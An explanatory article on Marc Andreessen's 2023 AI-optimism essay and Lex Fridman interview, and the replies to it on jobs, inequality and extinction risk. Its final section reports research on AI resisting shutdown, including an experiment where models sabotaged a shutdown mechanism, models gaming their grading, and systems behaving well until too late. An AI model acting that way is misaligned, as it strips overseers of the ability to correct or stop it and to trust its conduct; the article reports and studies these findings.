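# Marc Andreessen on the Lex Fridman Podcast, June 2023: his case for AI optimism and the replies to it

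## The episode, the essay and the AI debate of mid-2023

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer turned venture capitalist, and one of the best-known defenders of fast AI development. On 21 June 2023 he appeared on episode 386 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews hosted by a computer scientist. Much of the conversation was about *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay he had posted two weeks earlier. In both, he argued that AI will improve almost every part of life, that the fear that it will cause human extinction is unscientific, and that the safety rules then under discussion would mainly protect large companies.

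As a student at the University of Illinois, Andreessen led the team that built Mosaic in the early 1990s. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) describes it as the first easy-to-use graphical web browser that could run on a wide range of computers. Andreessen then co-founded Netscape, the browser company that grew out of that work, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). His essays also have a following. In "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011) he predicted that software companies would take over much of the economy, and in "It's Time to Build" (2020) he attacked Western institutions for their failures in the pandemic.

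Andreessen had money at stake in the AI debate. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* (Guzman, 2023), published in *Fortune* on the day the essay appeared, pointed out that many of the startups he invests in are built around AI. He has since gained a formal policy role as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast page from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

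### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and generate language. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023, and within weeks the debate over AI had spread from specialists to newspaper front pages.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter that same month asking for a pause of at least six months on "giant AI experiments". More than 30,000 people signed it, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). One of them was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, whose institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The signatories wrote of an "out-of-control race" between laboratories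 to build systems that not even their creators could reliably control. Making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend is the problem researchers call alignment.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the organisers wanted to halt only the training of models larger than GPT-4, a narrower request than much of the coverage suggested. Other research could continue, as could the use of products already on the market.

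On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most capable models. Existential risk is a broader term that covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over the future.

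By then, legislators were paying attention to the debate over AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a Senate subcommittee in May that Congress should regulate the technology, and the European Union had proposed an AI Act. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, noted that no AI regulation was yet in force. Andreessen was writing about proposed rules, most of them still in outline.

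### The essay

The essay appeared on 6 June 2023 and runs to nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen begins by defining AI as the use of mathematics and code to teach computers to understand, synthesise and generate knowledge in ways similar to how people do. He calls it "a computer program like any other", which people own and control. He adds that it is not software and robots that spring to life and decide to murder everyone, as in films.

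Andreessen's definition of AI includes human control as a defining feature. The signatories of the two open letters doubted that people would keep control of very capable systems, so a reader who accepts his definition has already accepted much of his answer on extinction.

He then sets out the benefits he expects, including a tutor for every child, faster science and less deadly wars, and asks why so many people are frightened. He blames moral panic, a social contagion that convinces people some new technology will destroy society. He writes that every important new technology set off such a panic, and he names electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. As evidence, he cites the Pessimists Archive, which collects old alarms about new inventions.

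The historical pattern is real, but a collection of alarms that look foolish in hindsight cannot show how often alarms are foolish. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who posted a copy of the essay with hostile notes in the margin, asked where in the archive one finds the people who correctly predicted harm. Andreessen partly concedes the point, granting that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. He complains that panic inflates concerns that may be legitimate and makes the serious ones harder to deal with. By his own account, then, each fear still has to be judged on its merits, even when the reaction to it is a panic.

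Before addressing the merits of the warnings about AI, Andreessen discusses the people making them. He borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for a coalition in which sincere moral campaigners and people who stand to profit support the same regulation. The phrase alludes to American Prohibition, which devout Christians wanted on principle and which made smugglers rich. In the AI version, the Baptists sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would gain from rules that keep out new competitors. He predicts regulatory capture, in which a regulator or a rule comes to serve the firms it was meant to restrain. He counts startups and "open source" AI among the losers, using "open source" for what specialists more often call open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

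The middle of the essay goes through five risks, each put as a question:

- Will AI kill us all? This is the extinction risk, and Andreessen calls the people who believe in it "doomers".
- Will AI ruin our society? The subject here is harmful content, such as hate speech and misinformation, and who gets to decide what a model may say.
- Will AI take all our jobs?
- Will AI lead to crippling inequality?
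- Will AI lead to people doing bad things? This covers misuse, for instance by criminals.

Andreessen rejects all the risks except misuse. As Guzman reported, he agrees that AI makes cybercrime and other harmful acts easier, and proposes using AI for defence, for example in systems that let people verify their identity and prove that their content is real. He ends the essay with a risk of his own, that China rather than the West will lead in AI. He argues that companies should be free to build AI as fast and aggressively as they like, but without government help in shutting out competitors, and that the private sector, scientists and governments should work together to make the West dominant in the field.

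Andreessen describes his opponents less carefully than he lists the risks. He says their demands range from a ban on AI development to military airstrikes on data centres. The airstrike proposal came from one writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued in *Time* for an international ban on large training runs, backed by force if necessary. Thousands of people signed the pause letter, which asked for six months, but Yudkowsky declined because he thought it asked for too little.

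In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen told the technology analyst Ben Thompson why he wrote the essay. Thompson published the interview on 29 June and had recorded it the week before, around the time the Fridman episode came out. He raised the cynical reading that Andreessen was an investor promoting his own holdings. Andreessen replied that the technology industry owes the public an explanation of what it is doing, and that few outsiders were giving a clear one. His more specific complaint was that an "a-technical, a-scientific" anti-AI movement had formed, which reminded him of the worst of the COVID years. He said he could have lived with the "hysterical freakout", but it had reached Washington and Brussels, and the resulting demands for laws had gone so far that he "couldn't just let that continue". He wrote the essay to intervene in a legislative fight,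 and it is one-sided, as such writing tends to be.

### The conversation

The interview lasted more than three hours. For the first ninety minutes, Fridman and Andreessen talked mostly about the internet, including the future of search, journalism, the history of browsers, Steve Jobs, JavaScript and Netscape. They also discussed AI, though more as a product than a danger. They considered whether assistants that answer questions directly will replace Google's page of links, and whether AI-generated text can be useful training data for the next models. Glasp's *Marc Andreessen* (2023), an automated summary of the video, calls the training-data issue a "trillion-dollar question".

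The argument about the essay starts at 1:30:22 in the podcast's own chapter list and lasts about 76 minutes. On YouTube, every chapter starts about four minutes earlier.

| Chapter | Starts at | Length | Matching part of the essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why AI will save the world | 1:30:22 | 8 min | The benefits |
| Dangers of AI | 1:38:20 | 30 min | Extinction |
| Nuclear energy | 2:08:40 | 12 min | No section of its own |
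| Misinformation | 2:20:37 | 15 min | Harmful content |
| AI and the economy | 2:35:57 | 6 min | Jobs and inequality |
| China | 2:42:05 | 4 min | The risk of not pursuing AI |

Fridman and Andreessen spend more time on AI's dangers than the essay's title would lead one to expect. The episode's chapter on dangers is nearly four times as long as the one on benefits, while jobs and inequality together take up six minutes. Misuse, the one risk Andreessen accepts as real, has no chapter to itself.

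Fridman is a friendly interviewer who mostly looks for a middle ground between panic and dismissal. The clearest example is in a six-minute clip that his channel released separately, *John von Neumann wanted to start World War III* (2023). Andreessen argues that scientists are bad judges of how the world should use their inventions. He calls their record "catastrophically bad", a line Fridman put at the start of the video. He says they have spent their lives in laboratories and tend to make up their ethics from scratch, without the depth that history, philosophy or theology would give it. Fridman accepts much of this. But the two agree that AI will reach bad actors who will use it in dangerous ways, so Fridman asks who should decide how to respond. He adds that the ethics departments of technology companies seem to him no better than the scientists, since their work often turns into "outraged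 activism".

Andreessen agrees that neither group is suitable. He calls it a hard problem and hopes for public intellectuals with judgment and humility, who are rare. He also gives elected leaders some role, although he had accused them of listening to hysterics. His answer is milder than anything in the essay, but it is thin because it includes no procedure.

In the same clip, Andreessen makes his main historical case, which appears in the essay only as a jibe at Robert Oppenheimer's show of guilt over the atomic bomb. He argues that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war because each side could destroy the other. He then condemns the people who passed the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union, saying that they acted on a moral forecast and may have prolonged the Iron Curtain by fifty years. These claims are hard to reconcile, because mutual destruction needs two armed sides, and the spies'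 own justification, which comes up in the conversation, was that they were creating such a balance. Andreessen concedes that nobody knows how the alternatives would have gone. His other example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who was so sure a third world war was coming that he urged the United States to strike before the Soviets had a bomb. The story supports the lesson that technical brilliance confers no moral authority. But that lesson also applies to Andreessen, who told Stratechery that he approaches AI as an engineer and who reasons from technical expertise to a verdict on what society should allow.

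According to TwinMind's *Marc Andreessen*, a machine-made summary of the episode, he also complains of a "sleight of hand" by which people shift from talking about AI to talking about AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary in ways that matter. He was using the term himself three years later. According to a profile of him published alongside the clip's transcript, he claimed in interviews in 2026 that AGI had arrived about three months before May of that year and that "we blew through it like tissue paper".

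The full episode had about 1.2 million YouTube views by mid-2026, according to Glasp, a count that excludes listeners on other platforms. The essay drew far more written replies than the conversation did. Thompson wrote that he generally agreed with it. Two friendly podcast discussions had ties to Andreessen's firm, a16z. Andreessen and Casado (2023), *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, appeared on the firm's own podcast, and Aarthi and Sriram's *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, in which he answered some of his critics, had Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at the firm, as a co-host. In *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, the European venture firm Point Nine welcomed his account of the benefits but objected to the rest. Jacobs was hostile throughout, as was the technology critic Paris Marx in the newsletter Disconnect. All of these responses were to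 the essay. The philosopher Sam Harris debated him directly on a separate podcast, listed in Summify's *Debating the Future of AI*, and they disagreed mainly about existential risk.

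## The benefits he predicts, and his answers on harmful content, jobs and inequality

In the essay, Andreessen bases his optimism on the claim that more intelligent people do better in almost every part of life, including school results, income, health, lifespan, parenting and life satisfaction. He calls this the most validated conclusion of social science. He argues that AI will improve all of these outcomes because it can give everyone far more intelligence to work with.

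Most of his examples are personal helpers. He predicts that every child will have an "infinitely patient" tutor, every adult an assistant that doubles as coach and therapist, and every scientist a collaborator. He thinks leaders' assistants may matter most, because one leader's better decisions affect so many people. According to TwinMind, he said in the episode that everyone would get an assistant with an IQ above 140, and that AI could reach and then exceed 160, which he gives as Einstein's level. He also expects productivity growth to "accelerate dramatically" and bring new industries, jobs and higher wages, a forecast from the essay that Fortune (2023) quoted when reporting on the episode.

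### From clever people to clever tools

His first premise is broadly right, though the link is looser than the essay implies. In a later talk with his business partner Ben Horowitz, Andreessen put the correlation between intelligence and most life outcomes at 0.4. If that is right, people one standard deviation above average in intelligence (about 15 IQ points) will typically be 0.4 of a standard deviation above average in income, for example, and intelligence will be associated with 16% of the variation in income (the square of 0.4). Andreessen used the figure to argue that a superintelligent machine would not automatically end up in charge, since courage and an understanding of other people matter too. That is reasonable, but a correlation of 0.4 also reduces the benefit he can expect from giving people more intelligence.

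The step from a correlation among people to the effect of a tool is harder to justify. Some of the correlation probably comes from causes that raise both test scores and success, such as good health in childhood or educated parents, which a chatbot can't provide. Some outcomes on his list, such as occupational status and leadership, also depend partly on how people rank against each other. If a hundred people apply for ten senior posts and all of them get the same assistant, ninety will still miss out. And a person with a brilliant adviser still has to ask the right question, recognise a bad answer and act on a good one.

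Experiments on the tools themselves are better evidence, and some of the results are encouraging. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, with much larger gains among the least experienced and almost none among the best.

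How much an AI tutor helps depends a great deal on how it is built and used, which Andreessen leaves out. The economist Bharat Chandar holds a view close to Andreessen's. In *Learning is Augmentation*, he calls AI a "tireless, patient, articulate Einstein on demand" and recalls learning in a week what would usually have taken months. Schoolchildren may use it differently. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who had an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems, but when they later sat an exam without it, they scored 17% worse than classmates who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed most of the damage, but students who used it did no better on the exam than the control group.

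His second argument, which is historical, is stronger. He writes that human intelligence produced science, medicine and engineering, and through them raised the standard of living "on the order of 10,000X" in 4,000 years. That figure cannot describe income per person, since 10,000 times a dollar a day would be $10,000 a day, but the argument does not depend on that figure. Growth came from people accumulating discoveries, so machines that add more discoveries should add to growth, whatever the correlation between IQ and income.

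In his margin notes on the essay, Jacobs objected that the list contains only successes, though people have also used intelligence to build weapons. He was particularly scornful of Andreessen's prediction that AI advisers will make wars less deadly by helping commanders avoid mistakes. Jacobs replied that states at war often kill large numbers of people on purpose, and better advice would help them do it. Andreessen's argument works only if the people who receive the extra intelligence have mostly good aims, or can at least restrain those who do not.

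Andreessen himself worries more that the benefits will never arrive. In *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, a January 2024 interview on Conversations with Tyler, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that doctors' licensing rules and teachers' unions could in effect outlaw AI in health care and education.

### Harmful content and the "thought police"

Andreessen's argument about hate speech and misinformation draws on his experience of social media, including the moderation disputes he has watched at Facebook since joining its board in 2008. He grants that no platform can allow everything, since nearly every society forbids child pornography and incitement to violence. But he holds that once a company has built a system to remove the worst material, governments and activists will keep demanding that it remove more. He calls this slippery slope "an inevitability". He says the same people are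 now making the same demands of AI, where he thinks the stakes are higher because AI is likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

Andreessen uses "alignment" here to mean policing what a model may say. Researchers who feared losing control of AI had used the word for that problem for years, and most of them have little interest in speech codes. Jacobs similarly noted that Yudkowsky is hardly a typical campaigner against offensive speech. He added that Andreessen never addresses the question in his own heading, whether AI will harm society. Moderators' history of overreach is a good reason to limit their powers, but it can't be used to estimate how much damage false or hateful material does.

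In the episode he was more constructive. According to TwinMind's summary, he feared a "centralized thought police" and suggested two alternatives. One is to filter on the user's side. Today, the company that runs a model usually decides what it will refuse, and every customer gets roughly the same restrictions. Under Andreessen's proposal, the model would answer more freely and software the user controls would screen the answers, so a parent could choose a stricter filter than a novelist.

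The filter would work well for material that users don't want to see. It would do much less to protect other people, because someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate, or a thousand fraudulent letters, will switch it off.

His other model is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful, so no central office decides what is true. The software estimates each rater's leanings from past ratings, discounts the support a note gets because it suits one side, and publishes the note if enough support remains. However, the method needs many raters looking at the same public post, and a chatbot's answer typically has one reader. The method could perhaps help write the general rules that a chatbot follows, but some company would still have to apply them.

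### Jobs and the lump of labour

Andreessen's answer on jobs is the most carefully argued part of the essay, and even Jacobs praised it for addressing the question. Andreessen says people who expect mass unemployment commit the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so any work machines do leaves less for people.

In a hypothetical town, 100 workers each earn $100 a day and spend all of it. Fifty of them are bakers. Then a new oven doubles what each baker can produce. For simplicity, the oven costs nothing and people want no more bread than before.

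| | Before the oven | After the oven |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves per day | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Bakers | 50 | 25 |
| Price of a loaf | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Spending on bread | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Spending on everything else | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| Workers in other trades | 50 | 75 |

Twenty-five bakers lose their jobs, but cheaper bread leaves the town with $2,500 a day to spend on haircuts and furniture, which is enough to pay 25 more people. Employment returns to 100, and the town has as much bread as before, plus more haircuts and furniture.

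Andreessen adds that wages rise, because a worker with better tools produces more and employers compete for such workers. In the example, however, the gain comes from cheaper bread rather than higher wages. A baker who used to make 100 loaves worth $1 each now makes 200 worth 50 cents each, so the baker's output still sells for $100 and the wage stays the same. The barber benefits from the cheaper bread as much as the baker does.

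This good outcome depends on three conditions. Competition has to push the price down, or the bakery's owner keeps the $2,500. The dismissed bakers have to learn to cut hair, which may take years that the table leaves out. And the new spending has to go to goods and services that people still provide. Past machines met the last condition because each did a narrow range of tasks. If AI could also cut hair and build furniture, doing a person's daily work for $20, no employer would pay a person much more than $20 a day for it. The amount of work would still not be fixed, but the wage could fall below what someone can live on.

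Andreessen writes that if machines replaced all existing labour, prices would drop almost to zero, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire "as many people and AI as they could". He never explains why they would hire the people. Economists usually answer with comparative advantage: as long as AI capacity is scarce, it makes economic sense to use AI where it is most valuable and leave other tasks to humans. That keeps people in work, but it does not by itself guarantee them a good wage.

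Other critics, Steven Levy in *Wired* and Paris Marx in Disconnect, focused more on labour and present harms than on the long run. Andreessen's argument is about totals and averages, which can improve while particular people lose decent jobs, and cheaper goods don't help someone when an automated system wrongly refuses them a loan. Jacobs pointed out that technology does destroy jobs, as the disappearance of loom-tenders shows, and asked whether the jobs that replace them are as satisfying. Andreessen addressed this last question in the episode, using the example of truck drivers to argue that new jobs are often better than the ones they replace.

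### Who gets the gains

Andreessen argues that greed will keep the owners of AI from ending up with all the money. The largest market for any product is the whole world, he says, so a seller makes the most by cutting the price until everyone can buy it. His example is Tesla, which used the profits from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper cars and made Elon Musk the richest man in the world. To support the claim that customers capture most of the value, he links to a summary of work by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the benefits of their innovations.

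He has been largely right about access. Free chatbots were available when he wrote, and in a16z's *Marc Andreessen’s 2026 Outlook* he describes the cost of intelligence as collapsing. But access to a product doesn't guarantee a share of income, and someone with an excellent free assistant may still have no job. In the Musk example, many customers got cars while Musk became extremely wealthy.

On The Jordan Harbinger Show, Andreessen himself raised the argument that the smartest people will be much better at using AI than everyone else. In the customer-support study, the weaker agents gained most, which is evidence against that argument, though the study covers one kind of job at one company.

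Dwarkesh Patel and Philip Trammell raised a deeper objection in their essay "Capital in the 22nd Century". According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, they argue that once AI makes capital a true substitute for labour, wealth will concentrate among whoever is richest at the time, and only a global tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. Ben Thompson accepted the logic but doubted the premise, because he expects people to keep wanting human company and things made by humans. They disagree about how much work will stay valuable because a person does it, and the availability of cheap chatbots doesn't resolve that question.

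### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found the clearest sign of displacement in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare people of the same age in occupations more and less exposed to AI. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, according to the August 2025 version. Employment of young software developers fell by nearly 20% from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed little.

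Technology companies had hired too many people in the pandemic, and interest rates rose in 2022, so AI is not the only possible cause. The economists partly accounted for this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hit the whole firm equally, but not of one that hit junior programmers in particular.

Humlum and Vestergaard reached a very different result in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including programmers, teachers and accountants, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time, but the average effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 1%. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could take over long programming tasks, so the finding is a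 weak guide to 2026. The two studies also don't flatly contradict each other, because an average over everyone already employed can hide harm to people starting out.

Students seem less confident about computing jobs. National Student Clearinghouse figures from October 2026 show undergraduate and graduate enrolment in computer and information science falling at American universities, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Press reports blamed AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. However, enrolment reflects what students expect of the job market, and visa policy also affects graduate numbers.

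Company announcements are even weaker evidence. In May 2026 Common Dreams contrasted Meta's cut of 8,000 jobs, and the software firm Intuit's cut of about 17% of its staff, with Andreessen's statement a month earlier that "'AI job loss' narratives are all fake". A *Fortune* headline from March gave his explanation, that companies are 75% overstaffed and AI is the "silver bullet excuse". He may be right about some companies, since an executive would rather credit a new technology than admit to overhiring, but the payroll results do not depend on what executives say.

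So far the evidence fits his claim that AI has not caused mass unemployment. It fits less well with his prediction that employment and wages will rise for the workers AI affects first, at least among young workers.

### His forecast in 2026

Andreessen has become more confident about the technology, but his forecast for work has not changed. He told the podcaster Harry Stebbings, in an interview transcribed by Versolexis, that the whole idea of labour displacement is "100% incorrect". He again presents AI as augmenting people rather than replacing them in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026).

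In that conversation, in May 2026, he also claimed that AGI had already arrived. By AGI he meant AI on a par with humans, according to TechRadar's *We crossed that about 3 months ago* (2026), and he credited models from several companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6. As evidence, he said that 99% of the time he gets a better answer from AI than from almost any expert he could ask. ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots* noted that he cited neither an industry consensus nor a scientific definition. Answering an investor's questions better than an expert is a remarkable ability, but answering questions is only part of most experts' work.

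The claim makes his position on jobs harder to defend. In 2023 he could point out that every earlier machine had left people plenty to do. If AI now matches a person at everything, the history of looms and tractors is a poorer guide, and he needs the argument about full automation that he left unfinished in the essay. More recently he has observed that AI makes people work more. He told Rogan about the "AI vampire", his term for how some workers become addicted to producing more and sleep less. Cowen also says he works much harder because of AI, but he expects total leisure to rise eventually and considers mass unemployment the less reasonable forecast.

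Andreessen's best reply may be that change will come slowly. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argues that utopians and doomers both expect it too soon, because the world consists of eight billion people with messy lives and institutions. A hospital may take years to adopt a system that already works, and staff can use those years to retrain. But this slowness also delays the tutors, medicines and record economic boom he predicted in 2023.

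## Whether AI could kill us: his argument and the replies

In the essay, Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" because it treats a machine as if it were alive. He argues that billions of years of evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, while AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He writes that it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

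Few of the people who answered Andreessen in print work on AI safety. Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster, Sam Harris a philosopher and podcaster, and Alan Jacobs a literary scholar. A writer at the venture firm Point Nine joked that Andreessen's sentence about AI having no wants could win a prize for the number of questionable assumptions it contains. *Why AI may not save the world* calls Andreessen's understanding "superficial at best", though its author is a private equity investor who claims no expertise and thinks AI could let people live almost indefinitely. The best-known safety arguments are older than Andreessen's essay.

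### Goals without life

When safety researchers say that a machine has a goal, they mean only that it behaves the way a chess program does. The program lists the legal moves, works out the opponent's likely replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best outcome. It isn't alive and feels nothing about winning, but it will take an opponent's queen, and if the opponent blocks one line of attack, it will find another.

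The computer scientist Steve Omohundro took the example further in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a chess-playing robot whose planning covers the world beyond the board. More computing power would let it look further ahead, and it can't win games once it is switched off. It therefore has a reason to acquire computers and to prevent the shutdown, though nobody gave it either aim. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that gaining resources and staying in operation help with almost any goal. An ordinary chess program does neither, because it models only the board and can't represent being switched off.

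Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, makes the same point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot sent for coffee, which can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. He and his colleagues also showed when a machine would accept being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, studied a machine that is unsure whether its plan will help its owner. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10:

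| The machine's choice | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Carry out the plan at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The last row assumes that the owner knows whether the plan is good and stops it if it is bad. A machine whose goal is to help then does best by leaving the switch alone. But if the machine is certain that its plan is good, the owner's decision adds nothing, and an owner who sometimes makes mistakes becomes an obstacle. The calculation is the same whether or not the machine is alive.

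Andreessen's reference to evolution does rule out some fears, since a machine that never had to compete for food or mates has no obvious reason to hate people or enjoy dominating them. But the main safety argument doesn't depend on hatred. In his debate with Andreessen, according to Summify, Harris compared the danger to the way people kill insects when they build something, without meaning them harm, because they have other priorities. Patel pointed out in his reply to the essay that the builders of the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want a meltdown. His example shows that a technology can do great harm without anyone intending it, but the fear is that AI, unlike a reactor, might work around the people trying to shut it down.

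The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general principle the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Some philosophers disagree, because they think a sufficiently intelligent being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Bostrom replies that a machine could know such truths without being moved by them. If the thesis is right, a very intelligent machine would not automatically be good. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not establish how likely a real system is to have a dangerous goal.

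Andreessen knew this literature. The Lex Fridman Podcast lists Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* among those he and Fridman mentioned, and he complained to Harris that Bostrom defines intelligence too vaguely. On Aarthi and Sriram's show, where he spent about seven minutes on orthogonality and runaway AI, he also said that "sophisticated intentions" are not the same thing as "sophisticated capabilities". That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a clever enough machine must develop a will of its own, but it is also close to what Bostrom says. If capability doesn't bring intentions with it, good intentions have to come from somewhere else.

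In today's systems, goals come from training. Developers repeatedly adjust a model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, but the score is an imperfect measure of what they want. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His forecast is one expert's judgement, but the mechanism he describes is an answer to Andreessen's question about where a machine without an evolutionary past could get a goal.

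Experiments have also produced the behaviour that Omohundro predicted. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when told not to interfere with it. In some versions of the test, a model did so in up to 97% of runs. The setting was artificial, and the results do not show that any model fears death. More probably, training had rewarded the models so strongly for finishing tasks that they treated the shutdown as another obstacle.

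### What would count as a test

Andreessen calls the fear of extinction unscientific. In the essay he asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?", what would falsify it, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. He complains that the only reply he gets is "You can't prove it won't happen!" He is right to reject that reply, because it would work equally well for any imaginary disaster.

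Scientists can test a prediction of extinction by testing the steps that would lead to it, though not by waiting to see whether it comes true. During the Manhattan Project, physicists worried that an atomic explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. They calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, so the reaction would die out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). Physicists could test this fear because they had a good theory of nuclear reactions, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a large neural network will do as it becomes more capable.

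Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published two weeks before Andreessen's essay, breaks the danger into separate claims. Bengio starts from the hypothesis that machines can reach human-level intelligence, because brains are themselves biological machines. Computers would then surpass people, partly because they can share what they learn much faster. Such a system could become dangerous if someone builds it to pursue a goal on its own and the goal doesn't strictly include human wellbeing.

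Evidence could count against each of these claims. A long halt in AI progress despite heavy investment would weaken the first two. The last would look much less worrying if developers could reliably give a model the goals they intended and confirm those goals in situations unlike the ones it trained on. Sceptics can reasonably say that Bengio's scheme gives no dates or probabilities, but it is still a set of hypotheses, which is what Andreessen asked for.

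His own position also needs a test. He predicts that people will keep control of machines that nobody had built in 2023, and he supports this mostly by definition. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published something close to such a test in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong aims. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

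The verdict supports Andreessen on the present danger, but it supports him less strongly on the future, since AI companies are working hard to remove those limits. METR also judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Andreessen's question about how anyone would recognise the danger zone is a good one, and three years later the developers still have no reliable answer.

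### Chips and the off switch

Andreessen also made a practical objection in the episode, asking where an evil AGI would get its GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run large models, according to TwinMind. He had reason to think of this in mid-2023, when well-funded startups were struggling to buy GPUs. Chips may stay scarce for a while, and in 2026 he discussed a coming shortage of computing power on a podcast that a16z republished.

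The objection works best against a story in which a program escapes onto the internet and multiplies without limit. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, which are expensive and hard to hide, but running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer, often only those in a single server. A system already installed in its owners' data centres could do harm with the computers it has, or persuade people to give it more. A shortage of chips would slow a hostile system down and give people more chances to notice it, but it wouldn't make the danger impossible.

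In a related argument, Andreessen told Harris that machines need electricity, so people could unplug a hostile AI or disable it with an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that destroys electronics. Summify calls this his "thermodynamic objection". Harris answered that society will come to depend on AI for health care, finance and other essential services. Unplugging it might then be impossible, or might itself cause a collapse.

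People's ability to switch AI off depends on how much they have handed over to it, which in 2023 was very little. But Andreessen expects AI to become the control layer for everything in the world, as he wrote in his argument about censorship. If he is right, switching it off will be extremely disruptive. People would also have to recognise that the system was hostile before they cut the power, and a capable system could behave well until it was too late.

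Andreessen's 2026 claim that AGI has arrived also makes his argument harder to defend. METR considers the current risk low mainly because of the limits on what AI can do. If AI already matches people, as Andreessen says, he can't rely on those limits for much longer.

### Models that can discuss right and wrong

A better argument is based on the AI that companies have actually built. LLMs learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including moral philosophy and everyday advice, and they usually understand what people mean. Much of the older writing instead described a machine that took its instructions literally, such as one that drugged everyone because it was told to make people happy. Andreessen told Aarthi and Sriram that "you can morally reason with an LLM today". In the Harris debate he called the models a mirror of human knowledge and moral thought, and urged people to study them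 instead of extrapolating from abstract scenarios.

That weakens the older scenario, since a machine that understands a request is less likely to misread it. But Yudkowsky had said in an interview with Patel that he did not consider the systems of early 2023 dangerous, so their good behaviour does not refute his forecast. A system that mirrors humanity will also reproduce some bad behaviour, and Harris noted that a chatbot had already urged a user to leave his spouse.

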